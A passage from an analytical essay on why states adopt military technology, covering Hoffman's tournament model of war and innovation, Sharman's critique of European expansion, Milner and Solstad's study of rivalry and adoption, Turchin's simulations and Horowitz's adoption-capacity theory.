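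Lack of money constrained even Spain, the largest power. In 1596 the Spanish secretary of war calculated that each soldier cost three times as much as in the previous reign. Spain's unpaid troops mutinied so often that mutiny became almost an institution. The Dutch, who paid interest on time and could draw on Amsterdam's wealth, could raise a million florins at 3 per cent in two days. Their war with Spain cost an average of 13 million florins a year in the 1620s and 19 million in the 1640s, yet Parker found no mutinies or financial crises.

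Germany's experience in the Thirty Years' War fits Tilly's order better. Parrott shows that states there fielded armies they could not administer. They hired contractors such as Albrecht von Wallenstein, the Imperial commander, who raised armies on credit and recovered the money by exacting payments from the territory they occupied. The system exhausted one region after another, and in the later seventeenth century governments took direct control. So the army came first in some places and the ability to pay in others, and each then helped the other grow.

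This weakens the argument that threat leads to adoption. Rivalry explains why rulers wanted bigger armies, but it explains much less about which rulers could maintain them. Spain faced as much pressure as any power in Europe, yet its army shrank by two-thirds between the 1630s and the 1650s. The adoption condition set out earlier assumes that any state willing to bear the cost *k* can do so, but many early modern states could not.

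### Europeans overseas

Parker extends the argument beyond Europe. Western European states claimed less than a tenth of the world's habitable land in 1500 and just over a third in 1775, and he attributes much of this growth to their combined use of heavy guns, artillery fortresses, sailing warships and massed infantry fire.

Jason Sharman, a political scientist, rejects this in *Myths of military revolution* (2018) and in his book *Empires of the Weak* (2019). He argues that European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas lacked the features that defined the revolution in Europe. The expeditions were usually small and often private, and they depended on local allies. When Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous allies, and smallpox had already ravaged the city. Europeans generally deferred to the strong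 states they met. The English East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, lost, and had to beg the emperor's pardon and pay an indemnity. StrategyPage's review of *Empires of the Weak* adds that the Ottomans, Mughals and Chinese were building large land empires in the same period.

The best reply to Sharman is that Europeans relied on ships and fortresses, which his emphasis on missing armies does not rule out. A bastioned port with a small garrison could outlast a large besieging force until a fleet arrived, as Portuguese Malacca did more than once. This explains how Europeans held a string of harbours, but not how they conquered Mexico or Peru, and much of the third of the world that Parker counts as European-controlled was land that Europeans claimed long before they governed it. On balance, Sharman's evidence makes it doubtful that European methods of land warfare gave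 Asian rulers a pressing reason to copy them before the late eighteenth century, but it has little bearing on the pressure that European states put on one another.

### The problem of learning from war

Sharman also doubts that rulers can learn much from war, an objection that applies within Europe too. Major wars are infrequent, conditions change between them, and every result has many causes, including numbers, leadership, money, morale and weather. A German prince would have concluded from Breitenfeld in 1631 that the Swedish system won battles, but he might have concluded the same about the Spanish system if he had waited for Nördlingen in 1634. Parrott thinks both conclusions are mistaken and credits the victories to experienced troops who believed in their own reputation.

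An observer could learn little about a new weapon from a few battles, as a rough calculation shows. If the weapon raised an army's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent (the *a* of 0.2 used earlier), an observer who judged only by wins and losses would need to see nearly 50 otherwise identical battles to have a four-in-five chance of telling it from a useless one at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If it raised the chance to only 60 per cent, he would need nearly 200. Few generals saw that many battles in a lifetime, and no two battles were alike.

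Rulers could also judge by evidence other than wins and losses. A gunner can see in a day whether a cannon breaches a wall, and an engineer can check on paper whether a bastion leaves any ground uncovered. Maurice and Willem Lodewijk tried their volleys on small units through the winter of 1594–95 before they drilled thousands of men. Sharman's objection therefore casts less doubt on the copying of siege guns and fortifications, whose effects people could test directly, than on that of drill, unit size or army organisation, whose value showed only in combat and even then unclearly.

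## Why constant war improved weapons in some regions and not in others

Early modern Europe's rulers fought almost continuously, and their guns, ships and fortresses kept improving. The historian Paul Kennedy and the biologist Jared Diamond have both argued that Europe's division into many states caused the fighting, and that the fighting drove the improvement. Hoffman (2015), in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, argues that war and division cannot be the whole explanation. Eighteenth-century India also had rival states, constant war and a busy market in weapons and soldiers, yet it contributed few improvements to gunpowder weapons. Walter Scheidel (2017), in a review with the same title as the book, asks why, if constant conflict sharpened Europe's military skills, it did not do so elsewhere.

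Hoffman explains the difference with a model borrowed from the economics of tournaments, contests in which competitors spend resources on a prize that only one of them can win. The model predicts when rulers will fight and how much they will spend, then links improvements in weapons to that spending.

### When rulers fight and how much they spend

Two rulers each decide whether to go to war over a prize worth *P*. The prize may be territory, a trade monopoly, a disputed throne, victory over an enemy of the faith, or glory. A ruler who enters the contest pays a fixed cost *b* to set up an army or navy and a tax system to support it. He then chooses how many resources to mobilise, *z*, measured in money. Each unit carries a political cost *c*, since taxing and conscripting people may bring revolt or turn the nobility against him. The rulers are numbered so that *c*₁ ≤ *c*₂.

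If both rulers enter, each one's chance of winning equals his share of the total resources, so a ruler who puts up two-thirds of them wins two times in three. The loser gets nothing. Ruler 1 can therefore expect

*P*·*z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂) − *c*₁·*z*₁ − *b*,

and ruler 2 can expect the same with the numbers exchanged.

Each ruler keeps mobilising until one more unit would add no more to his expected winnings than it costs him. Write *Z* for the total, *z*₁ + *z*₂. Ruler 1 stops where *P*·*z*₂/*Z*² = *c*₁, and ruler 2 stops where *P*·*z*₁/*Z*² = *c*₂. Adding the two equations gives *P*/*Z* = *c*₁ + *c*₂, or

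*Z* = *P*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂).

Dividing one equation by the other shows that a ruler with twice his rival's political cost mobilises half as much. Ruler 2 therefore wins with probability *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). Putting these results back into his expected gain leaves *P*·*c*₁²/(*c*₁ + *c*₂)² − *b*. If this is negative, he does better to stay at home. War therefore requires

*P* ≥ *b*(1 + *c*₂/*c*₁)².

Only ruler 2's decision matters, because ruler 1 always expects to gain at least as much from a war as ruler 2 does. If ruler 2 stays out, ruler 1 pays the fixed cost, takes the prize unopposed and mobilises no further resources. Hoffman counts this outcome as peace.

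Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the fixed cost is 10:

| Political costs | Smallest prize that leads to war | Outcome | Total spending on war, *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 40 | War | 50 |
| 1 and 3 | 160 | No war | 0 |
| 4 and 4 | 40 | War | 12.5 |

If two rulers each have a political cost of 1, they fight, and each mobilises 25. A ruler with a political cost of 3 would win only one war in four against a rival with a cost of 1. His expected gain from fighting, after subtracting the cost of what he mobilises, would be 6.25. That is less than the fixed cost of 10, so he gives way. With these numbers, no ruler fights a rival whose political cost is less than about half his own.

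Two rulers who each face a political cost of 4 per unit of soldiers and guns fight as readily as two who face a cost of 1. In both pairs, each ruler bears a total political cost of 25, but rulers in the first pair raise only 6.25 units each, a quarter of what those in the second raise. A historian who only counted wars would see no difference between the two pairs.

Hoffman's model also limits how much each ruler can raise from his subjects, so the ruler of a small country may give way to a huge neighbour even if his subjects pay willingly. The chance of war, *q*, which the earlier adoption condition took as given, now depends on how evenly the rivals are matched, and there is peace when one ruler is strong enough to deter all the others from fighting.

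So far, rulers fight only out of ambition, because a ruler who stays out of a war loses nothing. Hoffman notes that a penalty for failing to defend the realm works like a reduction in the fixed cost. If staying out carries a penalty of 5, the ruler with a cost of 3 will fight for any prize above 80 rather than 160, so he now goes to war for a prize of 100. Elizabeth I's England fits this version. It declared war on the much larger Spain because the queen was convinced that her regime was at stake and that she should strike before Spain overwhelmed her allies in the Netherlands.

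### How spending leads to better weapons

According to Hoffman, most military improvements before the nineteenth century came from learning by doing. Armies kept what worked in battle and copied what worked for the enemy. After losing the Seven Years' War (1756–1763), for example, the French made their field guns lighter and more mobile. In the early fifteenth century, gunsmiths in Frankfurt had learned in a similar way how little metal they could put in a handgun. They had no theory to guide them, and full-sized cannon regularly blew up in testing.

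In the model, rulers learn by drawing at random from a pool of possible innovations, with one draw for each unit of resources they spend on war. The innovations range in size from zero to *a*, the limit set by existing knowledge, and the rulers keep the largest one they draw. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that a single draw is no larger than *x*, then the chance that all draws are no larger than *x* after spending *Z* units is *F*(*x*) raised to the power *Z*. This chance shrinks as *Z* grows, so more spending tends to produce a larger innovation. If every size is equally likely, the expected size of the largest draw is *a*·*Z*/(*Z* + 1).

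An innovation of size *x* makes each unit of resources in the next war count as 1 + *x* units. The bayonet had roughly this effect, because it let one infantryman do the work of both a musketeer and the pikeman who had protected him.

The formula predicts the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. If a draw costs one unit of spending, the expected best innovation is 98 per cent of the limit with total spending of 50 and 93 per cent with 12.5, a gap too small to explain much. If a draw costs ten units, the figures become 83 and 56 per cent. Nobody has measured what a draw cost an early modern king, so the model cannot predict how large a lead Europe's heavier spending should have produced.

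Copying also affects how fast weapons improve. Hoffman uses a number *f*, between 0 and 1, to represent how easily a ruler can learn from what the other side did in the previous war. If each side mobilised 25, both learn from all 50 draws when *f* is 1, but from only 30 when *f* is 0.2. A region where rulers copy one another easily will therefore innovate faster, since each ruler benefits from experiments that their enemies paid for.

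In western Europe *f* was close to 1. Distances were short, and soldiers, gun founders and engineers sold their services across borders. The emperor Charles V tried and failed to stop Nuremberg's gunsmiths from selling firearms to his enemy, the king of France.

Armies learn less from using old weapons because they have already made most of the improvements that existing knowledge allows. A ruler who must also pay for mounted archers, as China's emperors did to fight steppe nomads, has less to spend on improving guns.

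Hoffman concludes that weapons improve when rulers fight often, spend heavily when they do, rely on gunpowder weapons more than on older ones, and face few obstacles to adopting innovations, including their enemies'. He considers these four conditions sufficient together, and thinks progress will probably stall if any one is missing.

### The evidence from Europe

Hoffman argues that Western Europe met all four conditions from about 1400. The principal European powers were at war, on average, 71 per cent of the time between 1550 and 1600. The share fell in each following half-century, to 54 per cent in 1650–1700 and 29 per cent in 1750–1800.

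In the model, learning depends on military spending rather than time at war, so progress need not have slowed as the share of time spent at war fell. Spending was very high, with governments putting between 40 and 80 per cent of their budgets directly into their armies and navies. In England, France and Prussia, the figure rises well above 90 per cent when subsidies to allies and the debts of past wars are included. By comparison, the palace of Versailles took less than 2 per cent of Louis XIV's tax revenue. In the 1780s, military spending, including war debts, came to more than 7 per cent of economic output in France and 12 per cent in Britain, compared with about 5 per cent in the United States at the end of the Cold War.

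In 1600, a French infantry force averaged about one successful shot per man every five minutes, because many of the men carried pikes and half the shots misfired. By 1750, every infantryman had a flintlock with a bayonet, a ramrod and paper cartridges, and could fire two shots a minute. This tenfold increase in the rate of fire amounts to 1.5 per cent a year, at a time when output per worker in farming grew by no more than 0.5 per cent a year and often fell.

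Prices also suggest that gunmakers became more productive. Pistols and spades required similar materials and skills, so if pistols became cheaper relative to spades, gunmakers had probably become better at making pistols. In England, the relative price of pistols fell to about a sixth of its earlier level between the mid-sixteenth and early eighteenth centuries. Across several English and French weapons, comparisons with the prices of ordinary metal goods imply a median productivity gain of 1.1 per cent a year, and comparisons with the cost of labour and materials imply 0.6 per cent. Both rates are fast for a pre-industrial economy, where productivity typically grew by 0.1 per cent a year or less.

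Some of the individual estimates are fragile. The comparison of English muskets with spades is based on only seven musket prices, and the estimated gain for French muskets is too small to distinguish from zero. But the method does not account for improvements in quality, so it probably understates progress overall.

Firing rates and prices show that weapons improved, but not that armies learned by fighting. A study of British naval captains by Daniel Benjamin and Anca Tifrea comes closer. They measured the navy's experience by the number of commanders who had already died when a captain took up his post, reasoning that later captains learned from fatal mistakes. They found that, with the amount and intensity of fighting held constant, this experience cut a captain's risk of death from 16 per cent in 1670–1690 to 0.1 per cent in 1790–1810. But the number of dead predecessors can only rise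 over time, and much else that might have kept captains alive changed over the same period. Hoffman reports, for example, that from 1779 a captain could break off a fight without risking a mandatory death sentence.

### Eighteenth-century India

After the Mughal Empire disintegrated, its successor states fought one another constantly with muskets and cannon. They also had access to European experts; south India alone had perhaps 2,000 Portuguese mercenaries as early as 1565. But Hoffman argues that the new states could not spend heavily, which made them like the rulers with political costs of 4.

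Mysore, in southern India, had perhaps the most effective tax system on the subcontinent, but it still had no regular tax revenue in 1725. Local elites kept much of the money. Late in the century its ruler, Tipu Sultan, tried to replace the tax collectors, most of them influential Brahmins who had long kept part of what they collected. The Muslim officials he appointed did not know the land's value or yield, and the reform failed.

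Indian rulers also fought for less secure prizes, because a victor might lose his throne to a relative before he could enjoy what he had won. If each ruler has only an even chance of keeping a prize of 100, it is worth 50 to him, which is still above the 40 at which rulers with equal costs go to war. But if each has political costs of 4, total spending falls to 6.25, an eighth of what two secure rulers with costs of 1 each would spend, so the model can produce constant war with very little learning.

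Indian commanders adopted new weapons and tactics, but most of the innovations came from western Europe, through imported arms, renegade experts and mercenary officers, many of them French. Hoffman counts the war rocket as the one significant innovation that spread from India to western Europe.

In India, rivalry pushed states to adopt new technology but not to develop much of their own. A ruler of Mysore needed good muskets because the armies he might face had them, but he could buy them or hire someone to make them, regardless of who had invented them, whereas improving on them took heavy spending over many years. A region's failure to innovate is therefore weak evidence of how much its rulers feared one another.

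The Indian states adopted new military technology but still lost to the English East India Company. The Company had money from Britain, support from the British navy and, after it took control of Bengal, taxes from one of India's richest provinces. Mysore, the Marathas and the Khalsa kingdom wanted European officers to drill their infantry, but they could not hire enough of them or train enough replacements. The Company lured some of these officers away with better pay, and others refused to fight against it.

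### Objections to the model

Guillaume Daudin (2016), reviewing Hoffman's book for the *Economic History Review*, doubts that violent, glory-hungry elites rationally weighed the costs and benefits of war, as the model assumes. He found the historical argument convincing but the formal model more of a distraction than a support. But a ruler can pursue an extravagant goal carefully. Hoffman points out that military contractors and officials watched prices closely, and that kings had good reason to preserve experienced soldiers, because training a replacement cost more than curing a wounded veteran.

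The pursuit of glory is a larger difficulty for the claim that threats force states to adopt weapons. Major monarchs rarely lost their thrones by losing foreign wars, so many of the wars that improved Europe's weapons began from ambition. Charles VIII of France, for example, invaded Italy in 1494 to pursue a dynastic claim, although nobody was threatening him. The Italians he attacked did face a threat, and they responded with the bastioned fortress. In the adoption condition, glory won in battle is part of the stakes, *V*, not part of *r*.

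The model's central quantity, political cost, is also impossible to observe. Hoffman infers it from taxes, reasoning that a ruler who raised little money in wartime must have found it politically difficult to raise more. In 1776 the average person paid about 180 grams of silver in tax in England, 61 in France and 8 in China. But low taxes could also mean that the ruler valued the prize less. In the model, total spending of 12.5 could come from a prize of 100 and a political cost of 4 for each of the two rulers, or from a prize of 25 and a political cost of 1 for each, provided the fixed cost is low enough that they still go to war.

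Hoffman assumes that the Ottoman sultans and their European enemies fought for the same prize, and concludes that lower Ottoman taxes must reflect higher political costs. Daudin points out that this assumption contradicts the book's argument that European monarchs especially valued glory. The evidence for the Indian states is weaker because no tax figures exist, and Hoffman has to infer high political costs from accounts of administrative trouble. His explanation of India is plausible, but it depends on those costs, which he has not measured.

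Hoffman is right that the essential difference is between having one ruler willing to fight and having at least two, so limiting the contest to two rulers weakens the analysis less than it might seem. If three equal rulers with costs of 1 compete for the prize of 100, the same reasoning gives total spending of about 67 instead of 50, and each can still expect a small gain. With a fourth ruler, all of them would expect a net loss from war.

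The two-ruler form of the model leaves out how alliances form, which Hoffman treats as settled in advance or as another way to mobilise resources. He acknowledges that alliances kept larger neighbours from absorbing small states such as Portugal and the Netherlands. Alliances may therefore help explain why no single ruler came to dominate Europe, a fact the model depends on but does not explain. Hoffman explains it through political and religious history, including the Western Church's opposition to any dominant ruler. The economist Dietz Vollrath discussed the book under the heading "dumb luck", in a post that Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* excerpts.

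The Asian comparisons cover several empires and four centuries, and specialists may well dispute parts of them. EH.net's review, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World*, acknowledges this but still finds the overall argument about China "quite convincing". The price evidence for Asia consists of only two Chinese prices and one Indian price. Relative to food, muskets cost three to nine times as much in early seventeenth-century China as in England or France, and guns were almost 50 per cent more expensive in India around 1800 than in Britain. These figures are consistent with slower progress in Asia, but Hoffman concedes that cheaper capital in Europe could also explain the gap.

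Hoffman knew which region had pulled ahead before he chose his four conditions, so he may have fitted them to the result. Western Europe met all four throughout, so Europe alone cannot show whether all four were needed. Changes within other regions give a fairer test. Hoffman argues that Japan improved its firearms while its warlords fought one another and stopped improving them after unification, as his model would predict.

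The model also implies that a state should start winning more wars when its political costs fall. Peter the Great made it easier to draft Russian serfs into the army, while the Ottoman sultans were losing control of local revenue. Russia lost 4 of its 11 wars between 1500 and 1699 and only 2 of 17 in the following century. The Ottomans lost 7 of 23 in the first period and 5 of 9 in the second. Both changes fit the prediction, but there were so few wars that neither is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The comparison also concerns victory rather than innovation, since both empires took most of their new weapons from western Europe.

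The nineteenth century appears to contradict the first condition. The main powers were at war only 23 per cent of the time between 1850 and 1900, yet their weapons improved very quickly. Hoffman argues that research replaced learning by doing as the main source of military innovation after 1800, and he uses a separate model of armed peace for this period. The second model makes his theory harder to refute, but it is reasonable because governments can fund research in peacetime.

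## Measuring whether rivalry speeds up adoption

Hoffman's prices and firing rates show how fast weapons improved, which is a measure of innovation rather than adoption. Most states can adopt what others have invented. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), cite estimates that foreign technology accounts for about 90 per cent or more of technology-based productivity growth in most countries. They then test whether states adopted new technologies faster when the international system was more competitive, using data on twenty technologies in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008.

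### How a threat can weaken opposition to a technology

Milner and Solstad start from a model of lobbying in which a new technology benefits consumers but hurts existing firms. Each group offers the government support, such as money or votes, and the amount depends on how far the government promotes or blocks the technology. The government then chooses its policy. Later the country may fall into a dispute with another state, whose strength is random. If one side is much stronger, the weaker one backs down. If they are close in strength, both escalate, and the stronger side is more likely to win. Defeat hurts everyone in the losing country, including the firms that opposed the technology.

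A more competitive system therefore increases the government's gain from being strong and shifts lobbying in favour of the technology, because firms also want to avoid defeat and so have less reason to oppose it. In the adoption condition used earlier, a rise in *q* increases the benefit of adopting, while the loss to domestic power-holders, *h*, stays fixed. But Milner and Solstad's model suggests that resistance should also weaken as the threat grows.

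In the model, competition is stronger when states are more equal. A few more railways will often change the outcome of a dispute between near-equals, but rarely when one side is far stronger. A weak state in an unequal world may therefore neglect new technology because catching up looks hopeless, even though it is in danger.

### The index of concentration

To measure how evenly power is spread, Milner and Solstad use an index called system concentration. A state's share of world power, *π*, is the average of its shares of six world totals: population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. With *n* states, the index is

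SYSCON = √[(Σ*π*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)].

The index equals 0 if all states have equal shares and 1 if one state has everything. Four states with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the total would score 0.26. If one had 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, the score would be 0.6. The index's actual value stayed between 0.22 and 0.42 over the two centuries.

The index is useful here only if low concentration means more danger. Milner and Solstad's *Online Appendix* reports that wars, militarised disputes and military spending were all higher worldwide when concentration was low. But these are world totals, which can rise just because there are more states. The share of states that entered a dispute in a given year is a closer measure of the danger one government faces, and concentration explains only about 1 per cent of its variation. Adoption was faster in years when that share was higher,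 which gives the theory some support independent of the index.

### What happened to adoption

The twenty technologies include railways, ships, lorries, tractors, telephones, electricity, two methods of making steel, computers and cash machines. For each country and technology, Milner and Solstad calculate the yearly change in the logarithm of the number of units, such as telephones or kilometres of track, per person. They stop counting a technology once its use starts to fall in the country that uses it most, so that a country sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived does not appear to be falling behind.

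The main regression uses 82,567 observations, each for one technology in one country in one year. It controls for war, civil war, how democratic the country is, and how widely other countries use the technology, weighted by distance. A fall in concentration of one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, goes with a rise in the average adoption rate from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year. At the higher rate, the amount of a technology per person doubles in about 12 years instead of about 16.

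They also averaged adoption across all countries and technologies to get one worldwide rate for each of 188 years. Concentration on its own accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in this rate.

Rapid adoption could change the balance of power, since steel and energy count towards the index. Milner and Solstad therefore ran Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series help predict another after accounting for the second series' own past. Past concentration helped predict adoption at every lag they tried, from one to four years, but past adoption did not help predict concentration. This is evidence against reverse causation in the short run, but a third factor could still move concentration first and adoption later. Recovery from a world war could be such a factor, but adding an indicator for the five years after each world war made the estimated effect slightly larger.

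### How far the worldwide figures can be trusted

The 82,567 observations make the result look more certain than it is. Concentration has a single value each year for every country and technology. Adding countries and technologies therefore gives a more precise average for each year, but no more years from which to judge the effect of concentration. Milner and Solstad's standard errors account for similarities over time between observations of one technology in one country, but not for shocks that hit all countries in the same year. The worldwide regressions avoid this problem, but concentration changes slowly, so 188 years contain far fewer than 188 independent changes.

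Other slow trends are therefore hard to separate from concentration. When Milner and Solstad add the world's average level of democracy to the worldwide regression, the estimated effect of concentration falls by about a third. They also try another measure of competition, the number of coalitions of great powers that could command half of the great powers' resources. Its effect disappears once they control for democracy, although the share of power held by the top four states still predicts adoption. Their controls omit world trade, which could spread telephones and tractors to countries whose governments felt safe.

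None of the twenty technologies is a weapon, although many have military uses. If governments promoted them for security, the effect should be larger for those that matter more in war. Milner and Solstad tested this by dropping televisions and cash machines, and the effect grew by about 20 per cent, as they expected. But in the appendix, leaving out transport other than railways also makes the effect larger, by 38 per cent, even though lorries and ships are among the most useful civilian technologies to an army. Leaving out communication technologies makes it 38 per cent smaller, which fits a security motive because telephones and radios matter in war. Taken together, the results support that motive only weakly.

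The evidence on individual countries is weaker still. In the main regressions, countries that had been at war the year before adopted technology slightly faster, but in some of these regressions the difference is too small to distinguish from zero. In several of the appendix models, they adopted more slowly. These mixed results do not refute the theory, because war gives a government reasons to modernise but also destroys factories and uses up money. A separate measure tracks military spending by a country's neighbours and by the great powers, with nearer great powers counting for more. When this spending nearly triples, adoption speeds up by only about a tenth of a percentage point a year.

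That last result matters because the claim that rivalry speeds up adoption compares threatened states with secure ones. Milner and Solstad instead set out to explain why many countries adopt many technologies faster in some periods than in others. Their study makes it plausible that rivalry contributes to such waves, but gives much less reason to think that countries with the most dangerous neighbours adopt fastest.

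### Sweden's railways

Worldwide averages cannot show why any government acted, so Milner and Solstad also examine Sweden's decision to build railways. The Swedish parliament had debated and rejected state funding for more than 25 years. Count Adolf Eugene von Rosen failed to raise private money in 1845 and again in 1847–48. Opponents warned that railways might spread cholera, and large landowners feared the political effects of industrialisation.

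The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and foreign affairs dominated the Swedish parliamentary session that opened the following month. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the minister of finance, argued that railways, like fortifications, were too important to be separated from the state. Parliament soon agreed to large public investment. The government put Nils Ericson, a colonel in the navy's mechanical corps, in charge of the main lines, and planners took defence into account when choosing the routes. By the early 1870s railways took almost 15 per cent of government revenue.

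Reports on the military value of railways had circulated in neighbouring Denmark for two decades, so the Swedes already knew that trains could carry troops. In terms of the adoption condition, their estimate of *a* had probably changed little, while *q* had risen. The war seems to have given railway supporters an argument strong enough to defeat opponents who had won for decades. This is good evidence that a threat can overcome domestic resistance.

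The Swedish case is weaker evidence about concentration. The index had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853, which in the main regression would raise adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. Swedish politicians were reacting to a war between Russia and the western powers, and they might have reacted the same way if concentration had not changed. The war also did not force Sweden, in the sense used here, to build railways. Sweden stayed out of the fighting, and railways cut freight rates by more than half, so the state might well have built them later for commercial reasons.

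### Military technology and the growth of states

Another group of studies examines how military technology affected societies after it arrived. In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013), Turchin, Currie and colleagues simulated the rise of large states across Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. They divided the land into squares 100 kilometres wide, and each farming square began as an independent community. Communities could acquire institutions that help large populations cooperate but take resources to maintain, such as a professional bureaucracy. These institutions were far easier to lose than to gain.

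The communities then fought. Size and institutions made a community stronger, and mountains helped the defender. An attacker twice as strong as its target succeeded one time in three, and an attacker of equal strength never did. The winner annexed the losing square and sometimes replaced its institutions. The more military technology the winner had, the more likely this replacement was. Military technologies such as chariots and cavalry started at the edge of the Eurasian steppe and spread from square to square.

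Turchin and colleagues compared their simulation's results with historical maps of states larger than about 100,000 square kilometres. The simulation explained 65 per cent of the variation in where such states existed. The figure fell to 16 per cent when military technology had no effect on the outcome of conquest, and to 17 per cent when the technology started in random places. The model has twelve adjustable parameters, and the 65 per cent comes from favourable settings, but the model still explained about half the variation across a broad range of settings.

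The simulation shows that elimination could have spread the institutions of large states. It cannot show that rivalry spread the chariot, because military technology in the model passes between neighbours at a fixed rate, whether or not they are at war. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020) again found that distance from the steppe helps predict where large societies arose, but the steppe might have mattered for reasons other than weapons, since nomads also brought raids and trade.

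Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, treated military technology as the outcome to explain. They recorded whether 373 societies in 35 regions had each of 46 items, including types of weapon, armour and fortification, over almost 10,000 years. They then used each region's conditions in one century to predict its military technology in the next. Regions advanced further when world population was larger, when they lay closer to the Silk Routes between eastern and western Eurasia, and when they already had iron and cavalry. Together with farm productivity, these factors explain 72 per cent of the variation, even when a region's earlier technology is left out of the predictors. The size of a society and the sophistication of its government had no detectable effect.

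"Rise of the War Machines" suggests that cavalry gave neighbouring societies an incentive to adopt it or develop defences against it, but its predictors include no measure of threat or war. Societies near the Silk Routes may have adopted military technologies because their neighbours threatened them or merely because they learned of the technologies from those neighbours, and the results fit both explanations. The analysis also moves in steps of a hundred years, so a society that adopted a weapon within ten years of its neighbour can look the same as one that waited ninety.

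*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), also from Turchin's group, compared 17 possible causes of the growth of complex societies. Farm productivity and military technology, particularly iron weapons and cavalry, came out strongest. This supports the simulation's main result with historical data, but it again concerns the effects of military technology, not why states adopt it.

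### Uneven effects of the same threat

The average effect of rivalry can hide opposite responses among states. Nicola Gennaioli and Hans-Joachim Voth, in *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (2015), modelled European rulers deciding whether to build stronger tax systems. In the model, when money did little to win wars, the threat of war discouraged rulers from building them because a conqueror might take the revenue. Once gunpowder armies made money decisive, cohesive states invested heavily, while divided states found the cost too high and stopped competing. Data on 374 battles are consistent with money becoming more important to victory. A weakness of this evidence is that winning can also raise revenue by giving a ruler more land to tax.

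If they are right, the same rise in danger can speed adoption in one state and lead another to give up, and Milner and Solstad's average would combine the two effects. Comparing countries in the same years is a better way to separate them. *The Army You Have* (2010), by Todd Sechser and Elizabeth Saunders, makes such a comparison for an actual weapon and examines why some armies mechanised more heavily than others between 1979 and 2001. But the tank was by then more than sixty years old, so the study shows how much armies relied on a familiar weapon, not how soon they adopted a new one.

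### Speed, compulsion and innovation

Milner and Solstad's study gives moderate support, for the world as a whole, to the claim that rivalry speeds up adoption. Sechser and Saunders's comparison bears on the claim only for the later spread of a mature weapon. None of these studies tests whether rivalry makes adoption unavoidable. Milner and Solstad record how fast countries adopted, but not whether slow adopters lost wars or had to accept a rival's terms. The 2013 simulation and Gennaioli and Voth's model come closer to testing this because states in them can be conquered or drop out, but those states lack institutions or revenue rather than a particular weapon.

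These studies provide even less evidence that rivalry drives innovation. *Rise of the war machines* counts a weapon the same way whether a society invented or copied it. Milner and Solstad tested whether more of the twenty technologies were invented when power was widely dispersed and found no link, but twenty inventions in two centuries are too few to settle the question.

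## What adoption costs in money, skills and reorganisation

Some states face a serious threat and still do not adopt a new technology, because they cannot meet the cost. The adoption condition represents this cost as a single number, *k*, which includes more than the purchase price. An army that buys machine guns must also train crews and mechanics, supply ammunition and change its tactics. It may have to retire officers whose skills no longer matter. A government with money can buy the guns in months, but the training and reorganisation can take years.

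A government that buys new guns without paying for the reorganisation they require can end up worse off than if it had bought nothing. In the earlier example, with stakes of 100 and an even chance of war, a weapon that raises the chance of winning by 0.2 is worth 10. If the guns cost 3 and the reorganisation another 4, a state that pays for both comes out 3 ahead. If guns without reorganisation raise the chance of winning by only 0.05, they are worth 2.5, and a state that buys only the guns loses 0.5.

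### Money and the ability to reorganise

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that to adopt a military innovation, a state must be able to afford the technology and to change how its forces recruit, train and fight. He calls the first requirement financial intensity, and it is lower when civilian industry already makes the components. The ability to reorganise depends on what he calls organisational capital. He looks for signs of it in how much a military experiments, how old it is and how narrowly it defines its main task. Money and organisational capital together make up a state's adoption capacity.

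The theory predicts which states will adopt an innovation and how fast. An innovation that is expensive but fits existing organisations should spread among rich states, so the established powers should stay dominant. A cheap but disruptive one should favour newcomers, since people in older organisations have careers and routines to protect. If an innovation is both expensive and disruptive, few states will adopt it, and the first to master it may keep its lead for decades.

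Horowitz's cases differ in how much money, new skill and reorganisation they required. HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 that carried heavy guns of a single size, made older battleships obsolete. Such ships were very expensive, but navies that already had battleships could crew and command them without building new skills and organisation from scratch, and all the major naval powers were building them within about five years.

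Aircraft carriers required far more reorganisation. A navy had to train pilots and deck crews, and admirals who had made their careers in gunnery had to give way to aviators. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the United States and Japan were the first to build their main striking force around carriers. No other navy's carrier force has come close to the American one since 1945.

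Nuclear weapons require a lot of money and scientific skill, but a government can assign a small arsenal to a specialised force and leave the rest of its military largely unchanged. A country's wealth does not reliably predict whether it has them. North Korea and Pakistan do, while Germany and Japan, which could easily afford them, rely on American protection.

Suicide bombing is the reverse case because it costs very little money but requires a group to learn to recruit and prepare people to die. Militants in Lebanon used it in the early 1980s, and the Tamil Tigers and Hamas took it up later, but older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not. Horowitz used a group's age to measure how hard it would find the change. In an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli objected that size would be a better measure of flexibility than age. It is also possible that the IRA could have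 adopted suicide bombing but didn't want to, since its supporters might have turned against it and it could plant bombs without losing the bomber. Researchers need evidence that a group wanted an innovation before they can attribute its failure to adopt it to a lack of capacity.

A state that cannot adopt a military innovation may have other ways to protect itself. Horowitz's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Diffusion of Military Power*, lists countering the innovation, forming an alliance and moving towards neutrality. The Soviet Union threatened American carriers with submarines and missile-carrying bombers, which cost less than a matching carrier fleet. Before 1914 the Netherlands planned to build dreadnoughts, but it never built them and stayed neutral throughout the First World War.

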